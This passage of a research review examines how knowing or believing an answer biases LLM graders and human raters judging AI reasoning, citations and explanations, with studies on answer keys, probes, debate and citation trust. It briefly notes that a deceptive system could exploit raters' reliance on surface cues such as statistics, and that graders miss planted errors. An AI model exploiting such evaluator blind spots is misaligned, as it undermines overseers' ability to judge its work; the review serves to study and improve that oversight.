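A grader's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined the internal activity of four open models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from this activity whether a solution was sound. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right 89% of the time on solutions the model had graded correctly, but it did worse than chance on unsound solutions the model had accepted.

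Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of bad reasoning. But they trained the probe behind this conclusion only on solutions where the model's verdict was correct, so it could have learned to predict the verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning. A second probe, trained on all the cases, also did poorly on the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. This is hard to reconcile with a separate analysis, in which a probe classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as bad while the model itself rejected only 23%.

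Their patching test is better evidence because it changes the model's internal activity and measures the effect. They took solutions that a model had accepted, each with bad reasoning but a right answer. They copied each solution but made the answer wrong, usually by adding one to the right answer. They ran the model on the copy and recorded its internal activity at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution, replaced its activity at that position with the recorded activity, and let it finish grading.

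The models' verdicts depended on the answer. They changed from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, varying by model, and overwriting a single layer was enough to change them in 14% to 47% of cases.

The test doesn't show that the right answer kept the model from detecting the flaw, because a grader can reject a solution for its wrong answer without noticing what is wrong with the reasoning. In one example, GPT-oss-20B accepted a solution to an algebra problem that was empty jargon. After the patch, the model rejected it because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and its quoted comments on the patched version don't mention the jargon.

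### Changing the answer and the reasoning separately

The natural next step is to change the answer in sound solutions too. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, did this in the text of the solution. They were testing CoT-Pass@k, a measure that counts a model's right answer only if an LLM grader also approves the reasoning. They took 720 correctly answered solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, made several altered versions of each, and gave them all to three graders. The acceptance rates were:

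| Grader | Original | One number in the working changed | Only the final answer changed | Wrong answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| R1-distill | 90% | 92% | 71% | 62% |

In the last column, the researchers replaced every instance of the right answer with the same wrong number, so that the working agreed with the final answer.

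If we treat the columns as the four cells of a 2×2 design, the effect of correctness is 72 points for V4-Flash, 54 for Qwen3.6 and 25 for R1-distill. The effect of evidence quality is −4, −10 and 4 points, respectively. These graders' scores seem to have depended heavily on the answer and hardly at all on the reasoning.

But the columns don't fit the four cells exactly. When only the final answer is wrong, it contradicts the working, so a grader judging only the reasoning could fairly reject the solution. And a single changed number may be a harmless slip in working that can run to many pages. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether the changed numbers affected later steps.

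In the two columns with wrong answers, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more solutions when the error ran all the way through the working, even though this damages more of the reasoning. They seem to have checked whether the working agreed with the answer. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers in both columns.

Reasoning can also influence judgements of the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) finds that weak LLM graders often accept wrong answers that come with fluent reasoning.

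Checking reasoning this way may tell us little more than counting right answers does. When Taşaltı and colleagues gave models 64 attempts at each problem, requiring graders to approve the reasoning lowered older models' scores by an average of 19.7 points and newer models' scores by 4.1 points. Newer models may well reason better, but these results can't establish that because the graders miss planted errors.

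### Graders with an answer key

In the experiments so far, graders had to work out or guess the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, compared LLM graders with and without an answer key. The same graders judged the same solutions in both conditions, so this is close to the comparison between blind and informed raters.

Three language models wrote solutions to 79 very difficult physics questions, and the researchers planted no errors in them. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 had right answers and sound reasoning, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but an error in the reasoning. Eight LLM graders were then asked whether each solution contained an error, and where. When the graders had the answer key, their instructions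 warned them that a right answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

Averages given by Yeadon and colleagues imply roughly these acceptance rates:

| Solution | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 66% | 76% |
| Faulty reasoning, right answer | 48% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, wrong answer | 35% | 5% |

Without the answer key, graders accepted faulty reasoning 13 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. With the key, the gap was 51 points. Yeadon and colleagues give a 95% interval of 26 to 51 points for this 38-point increase, and the gap grew for all eight graders.

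Much of the increase is legitimate for the assigned task. A wrong answer means there is an error somewhere, so a grader who has to say whether an error exists should use the answer key. Using it would be a mistake only if the developer wanted a score for the reasoning alone.

For solutions with right answers, the key mainly made the graders more lenient. They accepted more of the sound solutions and probably more of the faulty ones, and barely improved at telling the two apart. The rise for faulty solutions is uncertain because there were only 24 of them, and the interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 20. Most of the errors in these faulty solutions were also minor. Eight were in side explorations or were corrected later, and only two solutions had a serious failure in the argument for the answer.

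Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the graders false answer keys. For each solution with a wrong answer, the key listed that same wrong answer as the official one. Graders reported errors 66 points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. The solutions were identical in all three conditions, so differences in their flaws can't explain these gaps.

In 177 cases, a grader without a key had located the first error exactly. It accepted the solution in 1% of these cases when given the true key and in 55% when given the false key. An answer key can be a reason to reconsider a doubtful objection, but a false step is still false even if the final answer is right. This looks like the clearest evidence of bias in any of these experiments, at least for LLM graders.

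False answer keys also led graders to find errors that weren't there. When 50 sound solutions came with a false key, graders reported errors 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the additional reports, they blamed a particular step in the working instead of the conclusion.

Better graders were no less likely to be misled by a false answer key. Claude Fable 5 reported errors in 83% of the wrong-answer solutions it was tested on when it had no key, but in only 19% when the key gave the same wrong answer. A grader could be given a false key by accident, since Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 official answers they had reviewed closely to be incorrect or physically defective.

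### Graders that supply their own key

A grader without an answer key may produce one from memory. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, from the company Hosho, asked an LLM grader to find false answers to factual questions, varying what it saw. The grader flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw the question and the answer, 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% when it was given a passage containing the relevant facts.

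The researchers had predicted that hiding the question would make the grader worse. They think the question prompted the grader to recall its own answer and judge other answers against it, so it would reject a correct answer when its own was wrong. Their accuracy figures imply that showing the question raised detection of false answers by only about 5 points, while raising false alarms by 34. The wording of the instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the question may not have caused all of the difference.

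This experiment measured judgements of whether answers were true, not scores for evidence. In another experiment by the same researchers, which is closer to rating support, the grader checked sentences in news summaries against the original article and wrongly flagged 31% of the correct ones. When the researchers also gave it a good summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%. They suspect that it treated sentences missing from the human summary as unsupported, even though the article supported them.

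A model answer can therefore distract a grader who already has the source. The effect seems to depend on the task, because on questions with one right answer, adding the reference answer to the source made the grader more accurate. An answer key for a long AI report is probably more like the news summary, because a good report can include many true claims that the key leaves out.

### Puzzles and exams

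In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a small test with visual puzzles from China's civil service exam. Three LLM graders gave o1's reasoning on 40 puzzles a score out of 10 for how well it matched correct reasoning written by people. The graders saw the reasoning either with or without o1's final choice, which was wrong for 34 of the puzzles.

Including the choice raised one grader's scores by 0.8 to 1.45 points and another's by 0.25 to 1.05 points, and slightly lowered the third's. Bi and colleagues suspect that a final choice makes reasoning seem complete, even when the choice is wrong. The first grader's scores rose by a similar amount, 0.7 to 1.3 points, when the reasoning came from people and the choice was presumably right. So that grader's scores, at least, may have depended more on whether a choice was included than on whether it was correct.

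Real exams give weaker evidence because nobody controls which errors students make, but the work is more natural. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared AI scores with official ones and found that the AI sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking answer despite serious errors in the reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a geometry solution that reached the right area but omitted several required steps. An LLM grader marked it completely correct, but it lost marks for the omissions under the human marking scheme.

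Exams also include the combination that Sun and colleagues left out, sound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For example, a student may make a mistake in part (a) and then use the wrong number in part (b) with the right method. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how human teaching assistants graded such answers. Their instructions were to recheck the later calculations using the student's wrong number, and they typically gave full credit if the method was right. They also often gave partial credit for a sensible approach when the final answer was wrong.

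So people can give credit for sound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, at least when they have a definite procedure for checking the reasoning. The other cases, where the teaching assistants used their discretion, are harder to interpret because we can't tell from partial credit how many marks they deducted for the wrong answer.

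## Experiments on raters who already hold a belief about the answer

Yeadon and colleagues showed that an answer key changes how LLM graders judge reasoning, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with people. Searches up to October 2026 found no study in which researchers randomly told some raters whether an AI system's claim was true, or gave them an answer key, and then compared how the two groups scored the same rationale or citation.

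A few studies contain part of this design. In *GenProve* (2026), three expert raters scored how well a system's citations supported its answers, but all three had a reference to compare the output with, so there was no blind group. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes a check in which LLM graders rated answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, both with and without being shown the correct answer. But those graders were scoring how truthful the answers were, and seeing the correct answer ought to affect that score.

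The other experiments mostly involve weaker beliefs, such as the belief that an AI system is usually right. Many also measure whether people accept the answer, so their results only suggest how people would score the evidence for it.

### Telling people who wrote an argument

The human experiment closest in structure varies what people believe about the author. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people in the United States rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal for a long time, so people there should stick to the tradition.

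The researchers randomly told people that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about the author. All five groups rated the same comments, which people had in fact written with AI assistance.

The labels made almost no difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. People who weren't told who wrote the comments gave the fallacious ones an average of 2.40, and the two groups who thought an AI had done most of the work gave them 2.53 and 2.59. But people who believed a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, gave the fallacious ones about 3.36. Their ratings of sound and fallacious comments differed by only about 0.5 points, compared with about 1.4 among people who weren't told the author.

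If the label had simply made people more lenient, the ratings of sound comments should have risen too. The raters seem more like the skimming rater in the earlier example, who stops noticing how good the evidence is. The two groups with the favourable labels also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28.

A rater who knows that a claim is true might relax in the same way. This is only a guess, because a label about the author gives much less information about an argument's conclusion than an answer key does. The results for LLM graders show that generalising from one to the other is risky. The three models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated the comments about the same under every label, but Yeadon's LLM graders changed their verdicts greatly when given an answer key.

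### Researching an answer that is probably right

The 106 participants in the *Confirmation bias* experiment, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, knew that the AI system, GPT-4, was usually right, but not whether any particular answer was true. Over several weeks, they worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly.

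Participants gave a probability for each answer at three points: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research, in which they weren't allowed to use AI. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

The research questions didn't help. Participants who received them got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting everything GPT-4 told them. Part of the problem was the quality of the questions. Specialists who reviewed the ones accompanying GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

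On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The published averages make it possible to estimate how far they moved over the whole session. The researchers measured confidence in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and rises as p approaches 100%. In the group without research questions, confidence in the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average. Confidence in GPT-4's answer rose by 0.72 more when it was right than when it was wrong. Let w be the rise when it was wrong. Moving towards a wrong answer means moving away from the right one, so

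0.75(w + 0.72) − 0.25w = 1.17,

which gives w = 1.26. The rise for right answers was therefore 1.98. Someone who started at 50% and moved by these amounts would end up 78% sure of GPT-4's wrong answers and 88% sure of its right ones. The research clearly gave people some ability to tell the two apart, but they remained far too confident in the wrong answers.

### Was it confirmation bias?

The researchers think that seeing GPT-4's answer first caused confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' written comments suggest how this might have happened. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a reason to believe it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence for the AI's answer if the search would probably have missed one anyway.

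But much of the confidence was reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about surgery, but knows that GPT-4 gets three-quarters of these questions right, should be 75% sure of its answer before doing any research. After their research, participants were roughly 78% confident in the wrong answers, so on those questions they would have done about as well by trusting GPT-4 without any research.

Someone who researches a wrong answer can reason correctly and still become more confident in it. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to 80% after finding no contradiction and fall to 33% after finding one. Since the search finds no contradiction for 70% of wrong answers, most people who research a wrong answer will become more confident in it.

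But average confidence across all wrong answers should still fall, in this example from 75% to 66%. It can't rise if people start with the right level of trust and know how strong the evidence from a failed search is. So the average rise the researchers observed needs another explanation.

Participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first. In the group without research questions, only about a third of the total gain in confidence in correct answers came from reading GPT-4's answer, and the rest came during the research. If participants couldn't yet tell its right answers from its wrong ones, they would have been about 69% sure of both before they started searching, which is less than GPT-4's accuracy justified. Some of the later rise could then have come from participants gradually reaching a reasonable level of trust.

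The sources may also have been misleading. GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and a question that misleads a language model may also mislead a person with a search engine. The experiment had no comparison group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. If such a group had moved towards the same wrong answers, the cause would be the sources or the difficulty of the subject. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the error came from already having an answer in mind.

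*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In an online experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller compared an AI system that recommended an answer with one designed to help people examine hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept something and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. These results make the interpretation in *Confirmation bias* more plausible, although everyone in Benk and Miller's experiment had some kind of AI help.

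A person can also trust an answer without overrating the evidence for it. One participant wrote that their legal research hadn't brought them close to an answer, so "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This person apparently knew that the evidence they had found was poor. If asked to score it, they might well have given it a low mark while remaining confident in the answer.

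### Knowing the answer and deferring otherwise

People who already know some of the answers can seem to judge evidence well even if they haven't judged it at all. *Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help and did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that questioning the chatbot closely had helped.

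The reanalysis found the opposite pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The reanalysis suggests that many people may have answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

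This strategy can work well even if the person never evaluates an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. A chatbot gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the chatbot's answer on the rest, they will score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%, which is higher than either would score alone. The advantage over the chatbot disappears if the chatbot also knows everything the person knows.

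The message counts are only weak evidence that people did this. Harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers even if every message helped. The pattern was absent in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long piece of fiction. They had no knowledge of their own to draw on in that task, so the strategy wouldn't have helped. This absence fits the proposed explanation, but the two tasks differed in other ways too.

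The researchers followed this up with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer unaided. The language model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could chat with it freely did significantly worse, at 69%. A second group, who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, were right 73% of the time. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that these arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no clear advantage overall.

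Raters' accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well they rate evidence. If developers test raters on whether they accept true claims and reject false ones, a specialist may pass easily without opening the sources.

### Explanations of a model that behaves strangely

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, appear to have been the first to examine belief bias in how people evaluate explanations of language models. They studied forward prediction, a common test in which people see an explanation and try to predict the model's answer. If the model is usually right, people can predict its answers fairly well by working out the right answer themselves, so the explanation may get credit for what they already knew.

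Their two models answered questions by picking out words from a short passage. One was right about 75% of the time. The researchers trained the other to follow a strange rule, choosing the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. It was right only about 15% of the time.

The explanations consisted of highlighted words. A method called gradients picks the words to which the model's output is most sensitive. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate version, adds up this sensitivity as the input changes step by step from a neutral starting point to the real text. There were 123 participants, and each saw the model's actual answer after making a prediction, so they had a chance to learn how it behaved. They predicted correctly at these rates:

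| | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is usually right | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the strange rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

A researcher who tested only the first model would conclude that integrated gradients gave the better explanations. With the second model, the order reverses.

People's beliefs about the answer seem to have affected their choices. Without highlights for the strange model, people chose the true answer 48% of the time, even though they repeatedly saw the model do something else. This fell to 6% with gradients, but only to 22% with integrated gradients. People using integrated gradients seem to have had more trouble setting aside what they thought the answer should be.

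But the two models differed in what they had learned as well as in how well they matched people's beliefs. One had learned to answer questions and the other had learned a simple matching rule, and gradients may just be better at revealing that kind of rule. The reversal shows that the ranking depends on which model researchers test, but belief may not be the only reason.

In a second experiment, González and colleagues showed people highlights from two models and asked which model was likely to perform better. When one of them was the strange model, people chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the researchers replaced the strange model with an ordinary but weaker one, people were still right 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is about chance. In half of their comments on these highlights, people complained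 that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

The first comparison was too easy to be a good test of the explanations, because anyone can see that something is wrong with a model that relies on a random word from the question. Telling two sensible models apart takes more information, which integrated gradients apparently didn't provide, at least not in a form that non-experts could use.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) found a related pattern with explanations of an image classifier. In 73% of trials, people expected the AI to classify the image correctly. According to the paper's statistical model, without an explanation, their predictions matched the AI's answer about 33% of the time when the AI was wrong and 86% when it was right. With an explanation, the figures were about 47% and 83%. So explanations helped people predict the AI's answer only when it did something they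 hadn't expected.

These tests measure how well people predict a model's answer. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) is more relevant to evidence ratings because its participants scored the explanations. They rated highlights made by people higher than those made by integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had to judge this for themselves.

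The researchers had noticed a similar habit in themselves while preparing the study. They thought an explanation was good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen. They call this habit explanation confirmation bias and suggest that highlighted words may encourage it.

The result shows that a ranking of explanations can depend on whether the answers are right, even when raters have no answer key. It doesn't isolate bias, because highlights for wrong answers may really be worse. It's hard to mark the words that justify an answer if nothing in the text justifies it, so people may have seen little difference between the two kinds of highlight when the answer was wrong.

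### Arguments that change the belief

In the experiments so far, raters held a belief about the answer before they saw the evidence, but a rationale can also change that belief. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using 100 questions about social situations and everyday common sense. For each question, they had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against both the official right answer and a wrong answer.

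In one question, a person without a car wants to listen to talk radio in private. The right answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer by saying that people in many households share bedrooms, so privacy would be hard to find.

People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. Each answer had five ratings in each condition. The averages were:

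| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, right answer | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Social questions, wrong answer | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Common sense, right answer | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Common sense, wrong answer | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Arguments for wrong answers made those answers seem more plausible but, surprisingly, arguments for right answers made those seem less plausible. Together, these changes reduced the gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers by more than 40% on both sets of questions.

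Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make people doubt it. If someone insists that listening to the radio in a bedroom is plausible, people may wonder why this needed saying. They may also take "plausible" to mean merely plausible, and so lower their rating.

Some of these results may reflect a difference between two groups of raters. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to read an argument or not. If the new raters were more reluctant to use the ends of the scale, their ratings would be lower for right answers and higher for wrong ones, which is what happened. This can't explain everything, because arguments against the wrong answers pushed the ratings of those answers even further down. But the drop for right answers, which was 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other, is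 small enough that such a difference might account for it.

Language models didn't show the same drop. Arguments in favour of an answer raised their ratings of wrong answers, and also raised their ratings of right answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points. The researchers tested the models with and without arguments in the same experiment, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with people.

The initial impression of an answer also partly persisted. The regression that Palta and colleagues report for human raters implies that two answers that started one point apart would end up about half a point apart after people read the same type of argument. The true gap may be larger, because averages of only five ratings are noisy, which makes earlier ratings look less important than they are.

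People in this experiment rated the answer rather than the argument, so it provides no direct evidence of a correctness effect. A person might find GPT-4o's point about shared bedrooms weak and still become slightly less sure of the answer. The experiment does show that raters' beliefs can change while they work. If a persuasive rationale convinces a rater that a false claim is true, belief bias will then make the rationale look better than it is. A comparison between true and false claims could miss this bias completely, because the rater would be favouring the evidence for both.

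### Judges with strong views

People may hold more firmly to their beliefs on topics they have argued about for years. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges said whether a claim about the disease was true, discussed it with AI and then gave a final verdict. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, and in others, two copies of GPT-4o debated each other. The AI could cite relevant sources in both formats.

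The judges' general views were a poor predictor of whether they would be right on a particular claim. Before they heard any arguments, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%. Someone who firmly believes in masks may not know whether a homemade cloth mask works less well than a surgical one. A judge's first verdict on the specific claim is therefore a better measure of belief than the judge's group.

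The published results for the single adviser make it possible to work out how often judges ended up with the adviser's answer, depending on whether they had agreed with it at the start and whether it was correct:

| | Adviser argued for the correct answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed at the start | 90% | 81% |
| Judge disagreed at the start | 75% | 51% |

Whether the adviser was right made a difference of about 9 points when the judge already agreed with the adviser and 24 points when the judge disagreed. Selective scrutiny, or checking mainly the conclusions one doubts, would predict this pattern. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.38 for judges who agreed and 0.65 for those who disagreed, but the difference is only about as large as its standard error, so it may be chance. The claims that judges got wrong at first may also have been harder than the others.

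Judges who at first disagreed with the adviser changed their minds in about 60% of sessions, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that disagreement often leads to resistance. Judges who started with the correct answer switched to the wrong answer about half the time when the adviser argued for it. Strong views on a topic evidently didn't stop people from being persuaded about details.

Judges gave the correct verdict 70% of the time after hearing both sides debate, compared with 60% after hearing a single adviser. The benefit looked larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points), but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

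Another experiment independently varied whether a chatbot's answers included citations and whether they agreed with the participant's beliefs. The analysis covered 66 Americans who described themselves as liberal or conservative. They looked at screenshots of answers to political questions on topics such as gun laws, abortion and immigration. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, and to include either three citations or none. Participants then rated how much they trusted the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

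Participants trusted the chatbot's competence about 0.55 points more, and its morality 0.97 points more, when its answer agreed with their politics than when it disagreed. Citations had no significant effect on either kind of trust, whether or not the answer agreed with their politics.

The study had few participants, and each saw each type of answer only once, so it could have missed a modest effect of citations. Participants also saw the answers as screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources to check whether the citations were any good. They trusted moderate answers about as much as answers that agreed with them, so they may have been penalizing the chatbot for disagreeing rather than rewarding it for agreeing. If people rating evidence behave the same way, their bias would mostly lead them to give low marks to good citations for claims they reject.

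## How explanations and citations sway people who do not know the truth

Raters who don't know whether a claim is true may rely on the explanation or citation they are scoring to decide. So hiding the truth from raters, the remedy the next section examines, creates this risk. Most experiments on this problem measured whether people trusted or accepted an answer, and only a few measured how they scored the explanation.

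### Citations that few people check

Citations can affect people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets and showed its web address only when the person moved the mouse over it.

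Some people got "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions. Even the valid citations played no part in producing the answer, because the researchers searched for them afterwards.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance.

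Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, only 0.13 points above no citations. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives this 0.13-point difference a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The regression also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

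The gap in trust between valid and random citations is also hard to explain. People moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, and the two kinds looked the same until then. For those answers alone to produce the whole gap, trust in them would have to be nearly three points lower. But when people checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, only about half a point below the average for answers with citations. The people who got random citations may have been less trusting to begin with.

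People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Checking a random citation had no detectable effect on trust in later answers.

### Explanations compared with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

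The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right or wrong answer was correct. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. To make sure that people would need help, the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. (They don't.)

Participants gave their own answer and rated from 1 to 7 whether Theta's response offered "good justification for its answer":

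| Shown with the answer | Agreed, Theta right | Agreed, Theta wrong | Justification score, right | Justification score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

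The justification scores are more relevant to rating evidence. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, people gave right and wrong answers almost the same score. The explanations were probably not equally good, so these equal scores may not be the unbiased ratings a developer wants from blind raters. An argument for a false answer usually contains a mistake, and three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

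People noticed some of these contradictions but still rated the self-contradictory explanations generously, at an average of 5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.59 for the other explanations of wrong answers. They agreed with the answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% for the others.

Belief bias may also have helped make the scores equal. The researchers chose questions in a way that made the wrong answers seem more plausible, and people who saw an answer without an explanation agreed with the wrong ones more often. If raters judged explanations partly by how believable the conclusion was, the wrong answers would have received higher scores, which could have cancelled out a real difference in quality. Equal scores for true and false claims therefore don't prove that raters are unbiased.

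When people had sources, they scored the justifications for right answers about half a point higher than those for wrong ones. They opened a link in only 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. The difference was 0.96 points when they had opened a link and 0.42 when they hadn't. Reading the sources may have helped them notice poor justifications, but people chose whether to click, and may have clicked because they already doubted the answer. Even after opening a link, they agreed with 63% of the wrong answers.

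People seem to check sources more when someone is watching. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. So experiments with unsupervised volunteers may underestimate how often trained raters would check sources.

Whether explanations improve people's answers overall depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people got 53% of their answers right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, explanations would lead to more right answers than sources once the system was right about 75% of the time. But most of that advantage would come from people agreeing more often with a system that is usually right.

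### Evidence on the same screen

People are much more willing to read evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a percentage showing the system's certainty, and participants could open two evidence documents in the same window. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim.

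For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. This is a far larger difference than Kim and colleagues found, even when their participants had both an explanation and sources.

The location of the documents probably explains only part of this. Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, and the AI's stated certainty gave them another clue. Their participants could also decline to use a verdict without committing to the opposite answer, which Kim's participants couldn't do.

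Each participant was randomly assigned one of three types of explanation. One justified the AI's verdict, another described why the AI was or wasn't certain, and the third just restated the verdict and the percentage. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but it did affect how much they read. In the group that saw only the restatement, 83% opened all of the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with fuller explanations.

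People also rated how useful the explanation was to their decision, from 1 to 7. Explanations that justified the verdict scored 5.47 when the AI was right and 4.76 when it was wrong. This difference is unsurprising, since an explanation for a wrong verdict may well be worse.

The restated verdicts showed the same pattern, which is more surprising. A typical one reported only that the AI had judged the claim to be false, with 31% certainty. People gave these sentences 5.16 when the verdict was right and 4.24 when it was wrong. The format was the same, and the researchers had balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so differences in explanation quality can't explain the gap. People had often worked out from the documents whether the AI was right, and this seems to have affected how they scored a sentence that contained no reasons.

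This resembles a correctness effect with the evidence held constant, but the wording of the question matters, because a right verdict is more useful for making a decision than a wrong one. Kim's participants instead rated how well a response justified its answer, and they gave bare answers low scores whether the answers were right or wrong. But they mostly didn't know which answers were right, so the comparison can't show that the wording made the difference.

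Warren's participants also guessed at the quality of the evidence. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Someone building a deceptive system could easily exploit this.

### Reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some developers show users the trace, and others show a summary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how traces affect people who can follow some of the reasoning but usually can't solve the problem themselves.

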